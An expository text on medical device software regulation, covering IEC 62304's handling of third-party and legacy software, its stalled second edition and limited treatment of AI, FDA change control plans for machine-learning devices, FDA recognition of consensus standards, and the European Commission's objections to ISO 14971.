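Most devices contain software that the manufacturer did not write, such as an operating system. IEC 62304 calls this "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers ready-made software that was not developed for use in a medical device, and older software without adequate development records.

A pump maker that uses another company's operating system usually cannot find out how that company designed and tested it. The pump maker must instead record the operating system's name, supplier and exact version. For software in classes B and C, it must also specify what the device needs the operating system to do and what hardware and software the operating system needs to run properly. It must then check any list of known faults the supplier has published and consider whether any of them could lead to a hazardous situation. It must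 also evaluate each update from the supplier before adopting it.

These duties are easy to check but give limited protection. A supplier's list contains only the faults that someone has found and reported, and a supplier may publish no list at all. The amendment closed one loophole by barring manufacturers from claiming that a device's entire software system is SOUP.

The amendment also created a separate route for legacy software, meaning software lawfully on sale but without sufficient evidence that its maker had followed the current standard. The manufacturer reviews reports of incidents and near misses, reassesses the risks of continued use, and compares the records it has with those the standard requires. It then judges how much each missing record, and the work behind it, would reduce the risk, and produces those it considers worthwhile. The European edition of the amendment requires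 only system test records in every case.

By allowing this, the working group accepted that some required documents add little to the safety of a product already in use for years. Manufacturers needed this route because they had to show compliance to meet the European directives but could not honestly write a development plan for software finished a decade earlier.

### What the standard does not contain

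IEC 62304 does not set a maximum number of defects, a reliability figure or a test result that software must achieve. Under SW68, a manufacturer had to log, classify, review and resolve the errors it found in system tests, "but not necessarily" fix them. IEC 62304 takes the same approach. According to the AAMI edition, a manufacturer may reject a problem report as a misunderstanding, an error or an insignificant event.

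A pump maker could therefore release its dosing software with 40 known faults and still comply, as long as it had recorded the faults, assessed whether they affected safety and documented its reasons for leaving them. Releasing software with known faults can be reasonable, because almost all large programs contain them, many are trivial, and a late correction can introduce a worse one. But the standard sets no limit on the number or nature of the faults that remain.

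The manufacturer also writes its own tests and decides what counts as a pass. The standard does not prescribe a particular testing method, development sequence or document format. The manufacturer can skip a requirement that includes the words "as appropriate" by documenting a justification.

An assessor judges compliance by inspecting the documents and checking whether the manufacturer carried out the tasks required for the software's safety class. As with ISO 14971, assessors can agree more easily on whether a document exists than on whether the architecture it describes is sound or the tests are demanding enough.

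Even the simpler points needed interpretation. By 2013 European manufacturers and notified bodies had collected well over a hundred questions about the standard. Four experts from device makers, two from a testing institute and one from a trade association reduced these to 73 and drafted answers, partly so that notified bodies would apply the standard more consistently. The working group behind IEC 62304 and some notified bodies reviewed the answers.

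Team-NB also warns that manufacturers cannot infer full compliance with the software standard from a routine audit. When a notified body audits a manufacturer's quality system, it may take samples to see whether the company applies the standard. A testing laboratory can certify full compliance by examining the documents for a product or the company's development process, but manufacturers do not have to obtain this certificate. The standard also does not cover some European legal requirements, including those on usability, clinical evaluation and user instructions.

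### Why there is no reliability figure

The physical parts of a pump wear out, and an engineer can test a thousand motors, count the failures and estimate how often the next thousand will fail. Software does not wear out. Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, and the program fails whenever circumstances trigger one. A Therac-25 could treat one patient after another correctly until an operator edited a setting quickly enough to trigger a mistake in its software.

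The committee behind SW68 took this view. It called software failures "systemic", said their rate was difficult to estimate accurately, and thought it nearly impossible to measure whether software meets its specifications. Following ISO 14971, AAMI advised manufacturers without a reliable estimate to rely on the severity of the possible harm. IEC 62304 made similar advice a requirement through its safety classes.

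A simulator running one infusion every second could complete three million runs in 35 days, enough to support a limit of one failure in a million if none of them failed. But the result would support that limit only if the simulated nurses behaved like real ones, including in rare ways that nobody had foreseen. A simulation of the Therac-25 would have exposed the fault in Texas only if it had included operators who corrected their entries within seconds. Strictly, the manufacturer would also have to repeat all the runs after every change to the code.

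The Johner Institute argues that manufacturers can realistically estimate the probability of software defects, and it offers advice on how and when to do so. AAMI's wording, that accurate estimates are difficult, also leaves room for them. But even if a careful company can produce a reasonable estimate, assessors applying a standard would need an agreed method that gave similar answers no matter who used it. Without one, a required reliability figure would mostly test a company's skill at justifying its number.

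The committee could still have asked for more without predicting failure rates. For example, it could have required tests that run every line of code in software that could kill someone. That would not prove the software safe, but different assessors could check it with ordinary tools and get the same result. SW68 listed code coverage only as one of several points to address "as appropriate", and it gave no percentage. The explanatory annex gives no reason for omitting one. A fixed percentage might have suited some kinds of software badly, and it would certainly have added costs for the companies that held most of the seats.

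### The case for process rules

The main defence of IEC 62304 is that software written without basic engineering discipline is much harder to trust, even though such discipline does not guarantee safety. Leveson and Turner made this argument before the standard existed. A company that tracks its software versions can tell which pumps contain a faulty one. If it has linked each safety requirement to a test, it can see which tests to repeat after a change.

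AAMI also argued for requiring some of this work even for harmless software, because a manufacturer can show that its software is harmless only through a risk analysis. That analysis is unreliable if the company has not written down what the software does or if programmers can change it without leaving a record. Team-NB likewise describes the class A tasks as the minimum needed to demonstrate that software belongs in class A.

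Process rules also stay useful longer than technical ones. Like SW68 before it, IEC 62304 does not prescribe an order of work, so a company can comply whether it plans everything at the start or builds its software in short cycles. A rule tied to the programming methods of 2001 would have become burdensome long before the 2015 amendment.

These are good reasons to expect the standard to help, but AAMI did not measure whether it would. The standard's annex states that the minimum tasks are likely to lead to "highly reliable and safe software products", and its listed references are all other standards. Recall records offer some evidence of what happened in practice, at least for infusion pumps.

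The standard is probably weakest against missing requirements, which Leveson and Turner considered the most common kind of error. If a programmer implements a written requirement wrongly, a test should fail, but no test will cover a requirement that nobody thought of. The risk analysis gives reviewers a chance to notice the omission. If they miss it, the file will look complete, and two competent assessors could both approve it.

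## The failed revision of IEC 62304 and the arrival of AI in medical devices

Manufacturers still follow the 2006 edition of IEC 62304 with its 2015 amendment. Committees have been working on a second edition since October 2014 and may not publish it before 2029. Meanwhile, companies have started to sell devices that use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from example data rather than from a programmer. Most guidance on these devices has come from outside the revision.

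### Three ballots

An IEC subcommittee on medical electrical equipment and ISO's committee on health informatics ran the revision together. According to Värri and colleagues, the work of October 2014 was a restart. The project team planned to keep the three safety classes and the strictness of class C. The main change it planned was to extend the standard from medical device software to all health software.

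The committees put a draft to the vote in February 2018, and it failed, according to their officers' cover note to the next ballot draft, IEC's *Health software* (2019). The team revised the text and sent it out for comment again in January 2019. That year, Värri and colleagues wrote that the latest draft dealt with about 95% of the comments in a way that stakeholders agreed on. They said risk management was still under discussion, but they expected the national bodies to converge on something a majority could approve.

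The second ballot ran from 4 October to 27 December 2019. IEC's members approved the draft, but ISO's members and the European body CENELEC did not, according to the third draft's cover note, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Health software*. IEC's approval was not enough because the project was joint. The officers did not record why IEC and ISO disagreed. One possible reason is that the two organisations consulted different people, since a country's specialists in health informatics and in electrical equipment can easily disagree about the same text.

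A task group worked through the objections, and the third ballot ran from 1 January to 26 March 2021. This draft had an annex that matched its clauses to the EU's medical device regulation. The 2019 draft's table of contents lists no such annex, so the group may have added it partly to win over the Europeans. The committees never published the text. The Johner Institute reports that the project's status changed to "withdrawn" in late 2021 or early 2022. The CENELEC entry at iTeh Standards shows a decision to drop the European version, with a stage start date of February 2024.

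Christian Kaestner, who has helped draft the standard since 2013, said in Jama Software's webinar *IEC 62304 Edition 2* that the first attempt to revise it stalled because key stakeholders could not reach consensus.

### The second attempt

The team kept one thing from the failed project, a two- or three-page design specification that now guides the drafting. Kaestner says some national committees dislike it, but a majority accepted it, and the team is reluctant to depart from it in case the project stops again.

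The team sent out a new committee draft in early 2025 and received almost 1,500 comments. In *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, Kaestner and Furlong give a deliberately rough estimate of the work. If three people discuss each comment for five minutes, they will spend 375 hours between them, or about 47 working days. That is not much for a team with 20 or more active members, even if the real figure is several times higher. Most of the delay comes from repeated rounds of drafting, commenting and voting.

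In July 2026 the Johner Institute expected a second committee draft within weeks, a final draft no earlier than 2028, and publication perhaps in 2029. IEC itself forecast October 2028. The 2019 and 2021 drafts both advised countries to wait at least three years after publication before making the new edition compulsory. If the committee repeats that advice, manufacturers may not have to follow the new edition until 2032, 18 years after the restart. The standards for the EU's AI Act are also late, but by much less.

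### What the committees disagreed about

The cover notes do not list the objections, but the drafters' accounts and the changes between drafts show where the difficulties lay.

| | Edition in force | First attempt, 2014–2021 | Committee draft of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Medical device software | All health software | All health software |
| Levels of strictness | Classes A, B and C | Three classes in 2019, with the classification renamed "software process rigor level" in 2021 | Level I (roughly A) and Level II (roughly B and C) |
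| ISO 14971 | Compulsory | In 2019, compulsory only if a failure could contribute to a hazardous situation | Not compulsory |
| Older software | Separate route in the main text | Separate route in the main text | Guidance in an annex |

Health software includes hospital record systems and health apps as well as the software in an infusion pump. The drafters wanted the revised IEC 62304 to cover all of it because patients and families now use such software at home. Värri and colleagues also hoped that hospitals would require conformity with the standard when they bought software. They conceded that the required rigour might surprise companies that had never made a regulated product. The Johner Institute objected that the first attempt did little more than replace one term with another and apply largely the same tools to very different products.

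The wider scope also made it harder to keep the link to ISO 14971. 8fold Governance, a consultancy, points out that makers of health software that is not a medical device do not have to follow that standard or the quality management standard ISO 13485. The drafters therefore loosened the link in the first attempt and have removed it from the current draft. The Johner Institute found the loosened link inconsistent, because manufacturers did not always have to follow ISO 14971 but still had to define their risk controls according to it.

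Cybersecurity became urgent during the first attempt at revision. Värri and colleagues explain that manufacturers could largely ignore it when devices ran on isolated networks. Their draft required companies to manage security risks but did not mandate a particular security standard. The Johner Institute worried that manufacturers would think they needed a second risk management system. A separate standard, IEC 81001-5-1, now covers security in health software.

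8fold Governance warns that the change from three classes to two levels would add many requirements for software now in class B. According to the Johner Institute, the German committee is discussing whether manufacturers could use their development plans to bring back something like classes B and C within Level II. That would keep three categories in practice.

The rule for choosing a level would also change. Kaestner and Furlong say that software could qualify for Level I if it was very unlikely to contribute to harm, or if the harm was negligible, though the wording may still change. In the previous section's example of an infusion pump with an independent limiter, a software failure leads to one serious injury in two million infusions. That is very unlikely for a single patient, but it means 2.5 serious injuries a year for a manufacturer with 50,000 pumps in use. Two competent assessors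 could reasonably disagree about whether the software belongs in Level I. The team is working hard on an annex that explains "worst case", "unlikely" and "negligible harm", but the disagreement will probably remain unless the annex includes numbers.

The current draft also relaxes the rule that manufacturers must assume their software will fail. They would have to assume that it contains defects, but they could argue that those defects will rarely cause a failure. If they could not quantify the probability, they would have to assume the highest level. This describes software more realistically, but a company might also reach the lower level by arguing that its code is good, whereas today it has to add protection outside the software.

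Some other changes would be easier to check. Level II software would need a static code review, which examines the code without running it, and manufacturers would have to document the architecture of all software.

### A small place for AI

The new edition would apply to health software that contains AI, but its proposed scope, which BSI published for comment, leaves out data quality and the validation of "emergent characteristics" of AI. AI differs from other software mainly in these two respects. A program that looks for cancer on lung scans may consist of a small amount of well-tested code around a trained model. If the training data contained few scans of younger patients, the model may miss their cancers even though the code works as intended.

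The 2025 draft contained a new requirement to plan AI development, along with an annex of guidance. By July 2026 only the annex remained, and it added no mandatory requirements, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), which relays an account by the German engineering association VDE.

Kaestner describes AI's small role as a deliberate choice. In his view, IEC 62304 covers the process of making any kind of software, and other standards now in development should deal with AI data and algorithms. The timetable supports his view, because a detailed rule about machine learning written in 2025 might take effect after 2030, when it could well be obsolete. The device committees have not even agreed on what AI terms mean, and Kaestner leads an IEC group working to settle them.

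AI research also has few ways to influence a standard like IEC 62304. When Värri and colleagues reviewed the literature for the first attempt at a revision, they looked mainly at other standards, because a standard can refer to those directly. This helps explain why research had so little effect on their draft.

### Plans for changing a model

Regulators could not wait for the second edition. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, so a company that retrained its model every few months might need a new review each time.

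The FDA's answer was the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device. The FDA reviews these changes together with the device. The agency proposed the idea in a discussion paper in April 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA issued draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024, more than five and a half years after the discussion paper.

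The guidance recommends that a plan have three parts: a list of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, a description of how it will develop, test and release them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but it still needs one for a significant change outside the plan.

Suppose a company's software finds 900 of the 1,000 cancers in a set of test scans, and the company wants to retrain the model every year on images from newer scanners. In its plan, the company could commit to releasing a new version only if it finds at least 900 of every 1,000 cancers and raises no more false alarms than the old one. Two assessors with the same scans would agree on whether a version had passed.

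The company would still have to choose the test and the limit carefully. If it used the same scans every year, it might gradually tune the model to them without improving it for new patients. With fresh scans, chance alone could move the result by about 19 cancers in either direction, so a limit of exactly 900 would reject about half of the versions that were just as good as the original. The plan therefore has to state how large a drop matters. The company and the FDA settle this for one product, and a competitor's plan may contain a different limit.

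This works because the regulator can review each plan individually, while a committee would have to find one limit for all such products. Other regulators are following. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum circulated a draft on these plans, IMDRF (2025), in September 2025 and had finalised it by August 2026. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the document sets out principles for regulators and the main elements of a plan. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) notes that it applies only to software.

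### Guidance on risk and the first test methods

AAMI and BSI wrote BS/AAMI 34971, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. AAMI issued a first version in 2022, and the joint guide followed in 2023. The guide adds no requirements to those in ISO 14971. It follows the standard's steps and points out dangers that a conventional risk analysis might miss, such as biased training data or doctors who trust the software too much.

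The working group behind ISO 14971 then prepared an international Technical Specification on the same subject, ISO (2025). Members of ISO and the IEC voted on it between 28 August and 20 November 2025, and ISO then moved it to publication. It advises manufacturers to set acceptance criteria at the start of development and to keep test data separate from training data. It also covers models that keep learning from patients after sale. But it explicitly leaves the requirements of ISO 14971 unchanged, so the manufacturer of the cancer software still decides how many missed cancers are acceptable.

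Committees are also working on ways to measure performance. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence enabled Medical Devices* (2025) is the German version of a draft IEC standard with test methods for software that analyses lung images. A broader draft, DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), was open for public comment in Germany until 24 September 2026. Lung images are a sensible place to start because the software has a narrow task and specialists can often establish the right answer from a biopsy or later scans. With shared test methods, laboratories could compare products even if the committee never agreed on a passing score.

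Generative AI is harder to handle in this way because a system that writes free text can produce answers nobody thought to test, and its maker may not be able to list future changes in advance. In October 2026, American and British regulators were still developing frameworks better suited to such products, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

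## How the US Food and Drug Administration came to rely on standards

Since 1976 the FDA has had the power to write its own mandatory safety standards for medical devices, and Congress expected it to use that power widely. *Public Law 94-295* (1976) sorted devices into three classes by risk and gave the middle one, class II, the heading "Performance Standards".

Under section 514 of the device law (*Performance standards* in the U.S. Code), a performance standard is a federal regulation for a particular type of device. Where necessary, it must cover how the device is built, how to test it, and what results show that it passes. ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 leave most of these decisions to the manufacturer.

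### Why Congress turned to outside standards

The original procedure for setting a standard was slow. Before the FDA could propose one, it had to publish a notice giving anyone 15 days to ask for the device to move to a different class. It had to consult an expert panel and answer any such request within 60 days. Then it had to publish a second notice about the standard itself before it could accept an existing text, accept an outsider's offer to develop one, or write its own. Congress cut these preliminary steps in 1990, which suggests they had become a burden. Congress also changed the rules so that a class II device needed a performance standard only if the FDA found one necessary.

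The remaining procedure still takes about 14 months by the quickest ordinary route, or 16 with an advisory committee, plus the time needed to develop the tests, draft the text and answer comments. The FDA must justify the standard in a published proposal and allow at least 60 days for comments. If an interested outsider shows good cause, the agency must also refer scientific questions to an advisory committee, which has another 60 days to report. The final rule normally cannot take effect until a year after publication. If the FDA abandons the standard, it must give its reasons and, unless it has banned the device, start proceedings to reclassify it.

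In 1996 Congress told all federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, except where that would be unlawful or impractical. According to the FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018), this put into law a White House policy from the late 1970s. A year later, the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act added section 514(c), which directs the FDA to recognise appropriate standards from established national and international bodies. The FDA kept its power to write its own standards.

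### How a standard gets onto the list

Anyone can ask the FDA to recognise a standard. Under the FDA's *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020), applicants should name the products concerned, describe the tests or characteristics the standard covers, and give scientific, technical or regulatory reasons. Under a 2016 amendment, the agency has 60 days to accept all, part or none of the standard, and must publish its reasons.

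Groups of staff from different parts of the device centre review the text. An archived FDA procedure required each group to include people from the offices for device evaluation, science, surveillance and compliance. The staff who handle applications therefore hear from colleagues who track devices after sale.

The FDA considers how a standard was written as well as what it contains. The body that wrote it must have an open process, fair procedures, a route for appeals, a consensus rule and a balance of interests, meaning that no single interest dominates its decisions. The FDA says that ISO and IEC standards usually meet these criteria, although companies held most of the seats on the American software committee. Perhaps the agency looks at the whole chain of national votes, or is satisfied if other groups had a real chance to take part.

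The FDA will generally reject a standard if its methods are unscientific or unworkable, or if it conflicts with the law or with a standard the agency already recognises. The agency may also reject a standard that would hinder trade or innovation. Its guidance does not list the lack of a limit value as a reason for rejection.

If only part of a standard is acceptable, the FDA lists the clauses it does not recognise and explains why. It can revise that decision later. TechNation (2024) reported that ISO 5367, a standard for the breathing tubes used with anaesthetic and respiratory equipment, had moved from partial to complete recognition.

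The FDA gives each accepted standard a number and an information sheet in a public database. The sheet gives the standard's scope, the extent of recognition and the FDA's reasons. For a standard on one kind of product, it usually also lists the device types the standard may apply to. Manufacturers can cite the standard as soon as it has a number, even though formal recognition comes later, with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. These notices take effect immediately and have no comment period, according to an undated FDA presentation. The FDA had recognised about 1,190 standards at the time of that presentation.

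### The entries for ISO 14971 and IEC 62304

*FDA Recognizes New Version of ISO 14971* (Mezher, 2020) reported that the FDA recognized the third edition of ISO 14971 along with more than 100 other standards. The new edition, entry 5-125, replaced entry 5-40, where the 5 stands for quality systems and risk management. According to BioWorld's *FDA adopts revised version of ISO 14971, offers grace period*, manufacturers could keep declaring conformity to the previous edition for roughly three years, until December 2022.

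For a time, the FDA listed IEC 62304 twice among its recognized standards, as 13-32 for the 2006 text and as 13-79 for the version that includes the 2015 amendment. It set a transition period for the two entries in its 51st list of changes, *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (FDA, 2019), almost four years after the amendment appeared. The 64th list (FDA, 2025) came out in June 2025, so after the 51st the agency published a new list about every six months.

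Transition periods spare companies from repeating tests when a standard changes partway through a project. As a result, two similar new devices can reach the market under different editions of the standard for several years. The FDA may shorten or omit the transition period if a change deals with an urgent danger to health. A device already on sale keeps its clearance or approval when the standard behind it changes.

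### What a declaration of conformity replaces

A manufacturer can use a recognised standard by sending the FDA a signed declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the device, the standards, their recognition numbers and any options the manufacturer chose. The device must meet every requirement of the recognised text, and the manufacturer must finish the tests before applying. If the manufacturer changed a test method to suit its product, it can still use the standard but must send the data instead of a declaration.

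The manufacturer can run the tests in its own laboratory. Falsely declaring conformity is a prohibited act, and a device that does not conform as declared counts as "adulterated", the legal term for a product unlawful to sell.

How much evidence the FDA wants with the declaration depends on what the standard contains.

| Content of the standard | What the manufacturer should send with its declaration |
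|---|---|
| A test method and a limit | Nothing more |
| A test method but no limit | The limit it applied and a summary of the results |
| A limit but no test method | Supporting documents, including the reasons for its choice of method |
| Neither | A complete test report |

A standard encodes its requirement when it sets both the test method and the limit a device must meet. The FDA can then generally accept the manufacturer's statement that the device conforms, though it may request the data at any time. Reviewers need to see more evidence when a standard leaves more unspecified.

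The FDA gives ISO 14971 as an example of a standard that may be too general for a declaration of conformity to suffice on its own. Without looking at the underlying documents, reviewers may be unable to tell whether the company followed the standard or whether following it was enough.

The FDA's software guidance, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), asks for the risk management plan, the risk assessment and the final report. Reviewers look mainly at the plan's criteria for accepting individual risks and its method for judging all the remaining risks together.

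If the two pump makers from the ISO 14971 example both applied to the FDA, a reviewer would see how far apart their limits were and could question the laxer one. But the FDA says the criteria should come from the company's own process for deciding what risk is acceptable, and the guidance contains no figure, so the company still chooses its limit.

The FDA uses IEC 62304 more selectively. A manufacturer can declare conformity to the clauses on planning, maintenance and keeping track of versions instead of describing its own practices. It can also declare conformity to the whole standard, but the agency says this "is not needed", partly because the FDA sorts software into two documentation levels, Basic and Enhanced, while IEC 62304 uses three safety classes.

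Whatever a company declares, the FDA still asks for the software's requirements, diagrams of its architecture and results from tests of the complete system. It also asks for a list of every known remaining fault, with an assessment of how each affects safety and effectiveness. Under IEC 62304, a company's reasons for leaving a fault can stay in its own files, but an FDA reviewer sees the list and can disagree with the assessment. The guidance doesn't set a maximum number of faults either.

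### Accredited laboratories

A declaration is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Congress created a pilot scheme for accrediting test laboratories in 2017 and made it permanent in 2022. The FDA sets criteria for accreditation bodies and laboratories, and the accreditation bodies check the laboratories. The agency must accept an accredited laboratory's results unless it finds a reason not to. It can audit the results, suspend a laboratory or ask the manufacturer for more information.

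The scheme covers only certain recognised standards, including a group on the basic safety and essential performance of devices. Accreditation suits this group because a laboratory can, for example, connect a pump to a measuring circuit and read the leakage current. It would do much less for ISO 14971, because no laboratory test can show whether a company's policy on acceptable risk is sound.

The laboratories have a narrower job than Europe's notified bodies. They report whether a device passed particular tests, and the FDA decides whether the manufacturer may sell it.

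### A standard that became law

When the FDA recognizes a standard, manufacturers can still meet the law in another way. However, it made the quality management standard ISO 13485 compulsory for most manufacturers on 2 February 2026.

The FDA moved toward relying on standards over decades. Its *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) traces the history from the first manufacturing rule, which took effect in December 1978. In 1990 the agency began revising the rule to add controls on how companies design devices, and tried to bring it closer to the general quality standard ISO 9001 and a draft of ISO 13485. The revised rule took effect in June 1997. In February 2024 the agency issued the rule now in force, which replaces most of the FDA's own requirements with a reference to the 2016 edition of ISO 13485. This incorporation by reference, as lawyers call it, gives the standard's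 text the same force as if the FDA had printed it in the regulation.

The FDA says the old and new requirements are substantially similar when taken as a whole, but the new rule specifically requires risk management. The agency did not incorporate ISO 14971, so a manufacturer can still choose another method.

*Say Good Bye to cGMPs and Hello to ISO 13485*, a blog post by the law firm Reed Smith, objects that the FDA "no longer drafts" its manufacturing rules and no longer has to follow the federal procedure for making them. The first objection is largely right, although the FDA kept some provisions of its own, such as requirements on records. The second is overstated, because the agency adopted the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 through a formal rule and would have to amend that rule before a later edition could become American law. The device statute and its regulations prevail if ISO 13485 conflicts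 with them.

Incorporation also raises the question of whether the public can read the law. A federal agency may incorporate an outside text only if the people it affects can reasonably obtain it, but the text need not be free. ISO owns the copyright in its standards and sells copies. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the non-profit Public.Resource.Org could post online the standards that governments had incorporated into law. The standards in that case came from American publishers, not ISO. The public has a weaker claim to see a recognised standard such as ISO 14971, because it is formally voluntary, even though it shapes what manufacturers submit to the FDA.

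### What the FDA decides for itself

Conformity to standards usually satisfies only part of an application. The FDA reviews the whole application before it clears a device as equivalent to one already on sale or, for the riskiest devices, approves the device on evidence specific to it. Some applications need animal or clinical studies that no recognised standard covers. In its presentation on standards, the FDA told manufacturers that clearance seldom relies on standards alone.

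The FDA also inspects factories, and a certificate of conformity to ISO 13485 does not exempt a manufacturer from inspection. The agency replaced its inspection procedure on the day the new quality rule took effect. It can also order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious injury or death, whatever standards the device meets.

The FDA can also withdraw recognition from a standard it finds "no longer appropriate". FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Two New Guidance Documents on Voluntary Consensus Standards* pointed out that the 2018 draft guidance gave no criteria for this decision. The final 2020 version added none. This leaves the FDA free to act, but outsiders who think a standard has become too weak have little to cite in arguing for its withdrawal.

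### Borrowed expertise and its price

The best argument for this arrangement is the range of subjects the standards cover. The March 2019 list includes standards on condoms, contact lenses, athletic mouthguards, the top speed of electric wheelchairs and the wear of artificial joints. If the FDA wrote these standards itself, it would need specialists in each field and would have to update each standard through formal rulemaking. Accepting a declaration that a pump meets a standard on leakage current also gives a reviewer more time to examine the pump's dosing software.

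Standards also help companies that sell in more than one country. The FDA notes that manufacturers can often use the same standards, or their international equivalents, to meet European requirements. One set of tests can then serve both markets. The most direct savings go to manufacturers, but patients may also benefit if useful devices reach them sooner.

The argument against relying on these standards is that the companies subject to them help write them. Congress was wary of this when it designed the procedure for the FDA's own performance standards. An advisory committee on such a standard must include one nonvoting representative of consumers and one of industry, and full-time federal officials who administer the device law may not serve on it. The American committees behind ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 had no such limits. Manufacturers were the largest group, and an FDA official was co-chair.

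FDA staff have long helped draft standards. In the February 1998 notice that put the new law into effect, the FDA said its staff had helped develop many medical device standards. Taking part lets the agency raise problems early and understand what a standard means. It may also make recognition less of an independent check, since officials who helped negotiate a compromise have a reason to accept it. Because there is no comment period before recognition takes effect, a patients' group that missed the drafting stage can only write to the FDA afterwards.

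Manufacturers' influence over a standard matters more when the standard sets a limit, because a lenient limit saves them money. It matters less for a test method, which they know how to make workable and which other laboratories can repeat. ISO 14971 sets no limit on acceptable risk, so the FDA asks to see each company's own. The agency can then challenge a bad limit, but only one application at a time, in files that competitors and patients normally cannot read.

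Congress left the FDA a public way to decide how often an infusion pump may let a tenfold dosing error through. The agency could still propose a performance standard for the pumps, with a test for such errors and a maximum failure rate. It would have to justify that rate, answer the industry's comments and usually wait a year before enforcing the standard, which would apply only to infusion pumps.

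## How European law came to rely on standards, and what it took back

European law relies on standards more than American law does, and private notified bodies, rather than a public agency like the FDA, check the riskier devices before sale. The European Commission therefore has fewer chances to correct a weak standard. It can refuse to cite the standard, cite it with restrictions, or withdraw the citation later. Its long-running objection to ISO 14971 tested how much those powers can achieve.

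### The New Approach

Before 1985 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, wrote technical details into its product laws, which led to many narrow directives on single products. Ministers agreed on a different method in the Council of the EU's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985). Each directive would cover a wide range of products but contain only essential safety requirements, and products made to voluntary harmonised standards would be presumed to meet those requirements (the "presumption of conformity"). A manufacturer could ignore the standards but then had to prove that its product met the requirements.

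The main purpose was to help trade by preventing countries from using their own technical rules to keep out their neighbours' products. But public authorities kept their responsibility for safety. A member state could take a dangerous product off the market even if it conformed to a standard. If the standard was at fault, the state or the Commission could refer it to a committee of national officials, and the Commission could then have the standard removed from the list.

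Ministers also insisted that the laws state essential requirements precisely enough for certifiers to judge a product against them even where no standard existed.

The device directives did not always pass that test. The three directives covered powered implants (1990), most other devices (1993) and laboratory tests on samples such as blood (1998). The 1993 directive required an infusion pump to keep its flow rate "accurately enough" to guarantee the patient's safety. Without a standard that specifies how to measure the flow and how large an error is too large, two assessors could easily disagree about what that means. The directive also required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", but the main standard available on that point, ISO 14971, lets the manufacturer set the limit.

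### The objection to ISO 14971

In October 2010 a broad majority of voting members confirmed the 2007 edition of ISO 14971 without changes. A month later the Commission formally objected to several harmonised device standards, including the European version of ISO 14971. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014), which certifiers and industry wrote in response, recounts these events.

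In July 2012 the European standards body CEN published a new European edition of the standard with the same main text. Changing the requirements would have given Europe a different risk process from the rest of the world. BSI's *BS EN ISO 14971:2012 Medical devices* (2012) explains that only the foreword and three annexes changed. The annexes, one for each directive, set out how far a manufacturer who followed the standard could claim to have met the law.

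The annex on the 1993 directive in EN ISO 14971:2012 lists six essential requirements and describes only one, on side effects, as covered by the standard. Even for that one, it notes four differences between the standard and the law. Manufacturers had to do more than follow the standard to meet any of the six. The annex still reports that authorities strongly recommended using the standard, because in their experience it led to better compliance.

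The annexes list seven "content deviations", which are points where the standard fell short of the directives or could appear to. The table shows them alongside the reply that the certifiers and industry published in October 2014.

| Subject | ISO 14971:2007 | The law, as the annexes read it | Reply of 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible risks | The manufacturer may disregard them | It must reduce every risk and count it in the balance against benefit | Record every identified hazard and its risks in the risk management file |
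| Acceptable risk | The manufacturer sets the limit | It may not apply a limit until it has reduced all risks as far as possible and weighed them against the benefit | Base the limit on published standards or, failing that, on past data, medical practice and the state of the art |
| How far to reduce risk | "As low as reasonably practicable", which lets cost count | "As far as possible", with no room for cost | Cost will always play a part, but companies must not trade safety for business reasons |
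| Weighing risk against benefit | Needed only when a risk exceeds the limit | Needed for each risk and for all risks together | Always needed for the total, but for a single risk only if it exceeds the limit |
| Choice of measures | The manufacturer may stop once a measure makes the risk acceptable | It must use safe design, protective measures and information for users, unless an extra measure would not improve safety | The manufacturer may stop once the risk is acceptable |
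| Safe design | "Inherent safety by design", without a definition | Safe design and safe construction | Include construction wherever possible |
| Information for users | Can count as reducing risk | Does not count | Instructions that prevent a dangerous situation count, but notices about remaining risks do not |

The points on acceptable risk and on how far to reduce it mattered most. In the earlier pump example, Manufacturer A could leave out a maximum dose because its own limit for acceptable risk was lax. Under the annexes, it would have had to add a maximum dose if it could, regardless of that limit.

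But the annexes put no other limit in its place. After adding a maximum dose, A could fit a second flow sensor, then a third, and each would reduce the risk a little. If cost does not count, it is hard to say when A may stop. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group made this objection and added that devices built under such a rule might become too expensive for many patients. It also reported that manufacturers, notified bodies and national authorities interpreted the seven points differently, and so still disagreed about what the law required.

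### How strong was industry's reply?

Six of the 18 people who wrote the reply worked for certification organisations, and the other 12 worked for manufacturers or their trade associations. One of the 12 was van Vroonhoven, who later led the revision of ISO 14971. The group described its paper as guidance, and according to the cover, the Commission had not accepted it.

Its best argument concerned cost. Under the 1993 directive's preamble, "reducing" risk must be interpreted in a way that takes account of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". This wording, there from the start, is hard to reconcile with the annexes' claim that the directive left no room for cost. The preamble allows for limited resources without letting a company put profit before safety.

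The group also had a point about information for users. An instruction to clamp the tube before changing a syringe can prevent an overdose, but a notice that overdoses sometimes occur probably won't. Under the annexes, neither counted as reducing risk.

The reply was much weaker on acceptable risk. It advised manufacturers to treat a risk as acceptable if death or a serious decline in health was "unlikely". Manufacturer A's pump would probably have passed unchanged. The advice gave manufacturers back most of the discretion that the annexes had taken away.

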